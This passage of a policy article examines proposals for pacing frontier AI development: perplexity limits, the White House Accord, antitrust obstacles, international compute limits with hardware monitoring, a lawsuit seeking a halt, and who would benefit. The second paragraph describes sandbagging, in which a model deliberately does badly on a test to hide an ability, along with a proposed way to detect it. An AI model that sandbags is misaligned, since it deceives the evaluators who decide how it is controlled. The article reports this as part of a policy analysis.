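Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would look weaker than it was. Pachocki himself lists other problems, including that companies are difficult to compare. If every company used OpenAI's test collection, a rival could train on it and get an artificially good or bad score. An outside evaluator could reduce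 this problem by keeping a separate collection secret.

Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of pacing, and would use them together. Extending the limit to cover test results after reinforcement learning would close the largest gap. Testers would then have to watch for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The AI Futures Project suggests giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, since a model hiding an ability should then improve suspiciously fast.

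### The White House Accord

The companies' agreement with the government, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is much weaker. They signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

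The six companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors are supposed to apply. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop their own models, are not among them.

The Accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and Gan's model suggests that safety controls alone would do little to slow the race. The Accord could still help prepare for a later limit on compute or research. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and auditors who already know a company's systems could check whether the company complies with such a limit. But a company that pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one, so it matters a lot who writes the January standards.

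### Antitrust law

US antitrust law may prevent the companies from agreeing on a stronger limit by themselves. It bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could count as one. A safety motive may not protect the companies, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for the society's ban on competitive bidding.

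A company can legally slow down on its own or because a law requires all companies to. The legality is less clear if each company announces that it will stop at a certain point as long as the others do. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that companies could follow individually, which may be easier to defend, but a court could still treat a series of conditional promises as an agreement.

Government support would reduce the antitrust risk. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust claims when they take part in approved voluntary agreements for national defence. The government used it this way to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not plan to challenge an agreement, but states and private parties could still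 sue.

Any antitrust exemption would need narrow terms, because executives who met to discuss a limit on training could easily start discussing prices. Regulators would have good reason to attend the meetings.

### Extending a limit abroad

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation and American algorithms. On this estimate, the United States could slow down alone for up to a year and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. A slowdown that included China could last much longer.

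Inspections would be harder abroad than inside American companies, where auditors have legal authority, because a foreign government can build secret data centres or tamper with monitoring equipment. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends developing hardware checks now, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. These might show whether a data centre was training a model or only serving customers, but they would not find chips outside the agreement.

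A long agreement could also make its collapse more dangerous. If both countries kept building data centres without using them for training, each would have an enormous stock of compute ready for a sudden race.

Under a much stricter proposal, the United States and China would lead an agreement to ban training above 10²⁴ computing operations until developers could build superintelligence safely. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Governments would track advanced chips and check what companies used them for. The agreement would also have to restrict some research, because better algorithms can get more out of the same compute.

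Proponents of this plan accept that it would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, hurt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It might also make authoritarian control easier. But they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Neither Trump nor Xi has shown any interest in a limit this strict.

### A lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

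A court order would bind all five developers at once, without an antitrust exemption or a vote in Congress. But a judge would have to decide where ordinary development ends and the most advanced development begins, a problem the pacing proposals have not fully solved. Judges may also be reluctant to stop a whole industry's research over a disaster that has not happened.

As an unwelcome side effect of the suit, lawyers may advise executives to give fewer public warnings if those warnings can become evidence against the company.

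### Who would gain from a slowdown

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want pacing because it would protect them from competition. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), written before the current proposals, the investor Marc Andreessen made this argument about AI safety rules in general. He compared some AI executives to the bootleggers who profited when the United States banned alcohol, and warned of a government-protected cartel. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, so it has its own interest in light regulation.

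The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that the regulatory capture story does not fit. Whether it fits depends a lot on the type of limit, because each type would benefit different companies.

| Limit | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share for customers | Developers with many customers | Developers with few, and start-ups that only do research |
| Waiting period | Developers whose models help their research least | The developer with the best AI researchers |
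| Limit on capability | Developers that are still below it | The leader |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Large developers, which can easily afford them | Smaller developers, if the rule covers them |
| Limit on risk | Developers with strong safety evidence or friends in government | Developers with weak evidence or enemies there |

Of these plans, the one requiring developers to use a minimum share of their computing for customers is the most open to the suspicion that it would protect established companies from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could fill 70% of their data centres with customers' work much more easily than a new company that had not yet sold anything, and such a company might be unable to do frontier research. Legislators could avoid this by exempting developers below a certain size. The rule would also push developers to sell more of their computing, which should make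 existing models cheaper, whereas a normal cartel raises prices by selling less.

A limit on capability would protect the leader even less, because it would hold back OpenAI or Anthropic while Meta and smaller rivals caught up. A company that wanted to keep its lead would prefer a rule that slowed everyone by the same proportion, or one that only it could afford to follow.

The leading companies could all gain from slowing down together, even without keeping competitors out of the market. If nobody released a better model for a year, each could earn more from its existing models and spend less on training new ones. This would be especially useful to OpenAI after its fundraising difficulties in the autumn. Suppliers such as Nvidia would have the opposite interest, because developers would probably order fewer chips if they trained fewer models.

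Another objection is that arguments about superintelligence distract people from harm AI already does. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in *The real AI fight* (2023) that people who fear superintelligence and people who want to hurry towards it share an exaggerated view of the technology. A perplexity limit would not help someone who had lost a job or been refused a loan because of AI. Incident reports and outside testing could help with some present harms, such as cyberattacks, even if superintelligence were never built.

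Anthropic's record supports both sides of the argument about its motives. Amodei has asked for a government power to stop his company from training a model, which a company that cared only about keeping competitors out would be unlikely to want. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October suggested that it did want to keep competitors out. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model is more convincing evidence of sincerity than either document, because the delay sets Anthropic back while its competitors remain free to continue.
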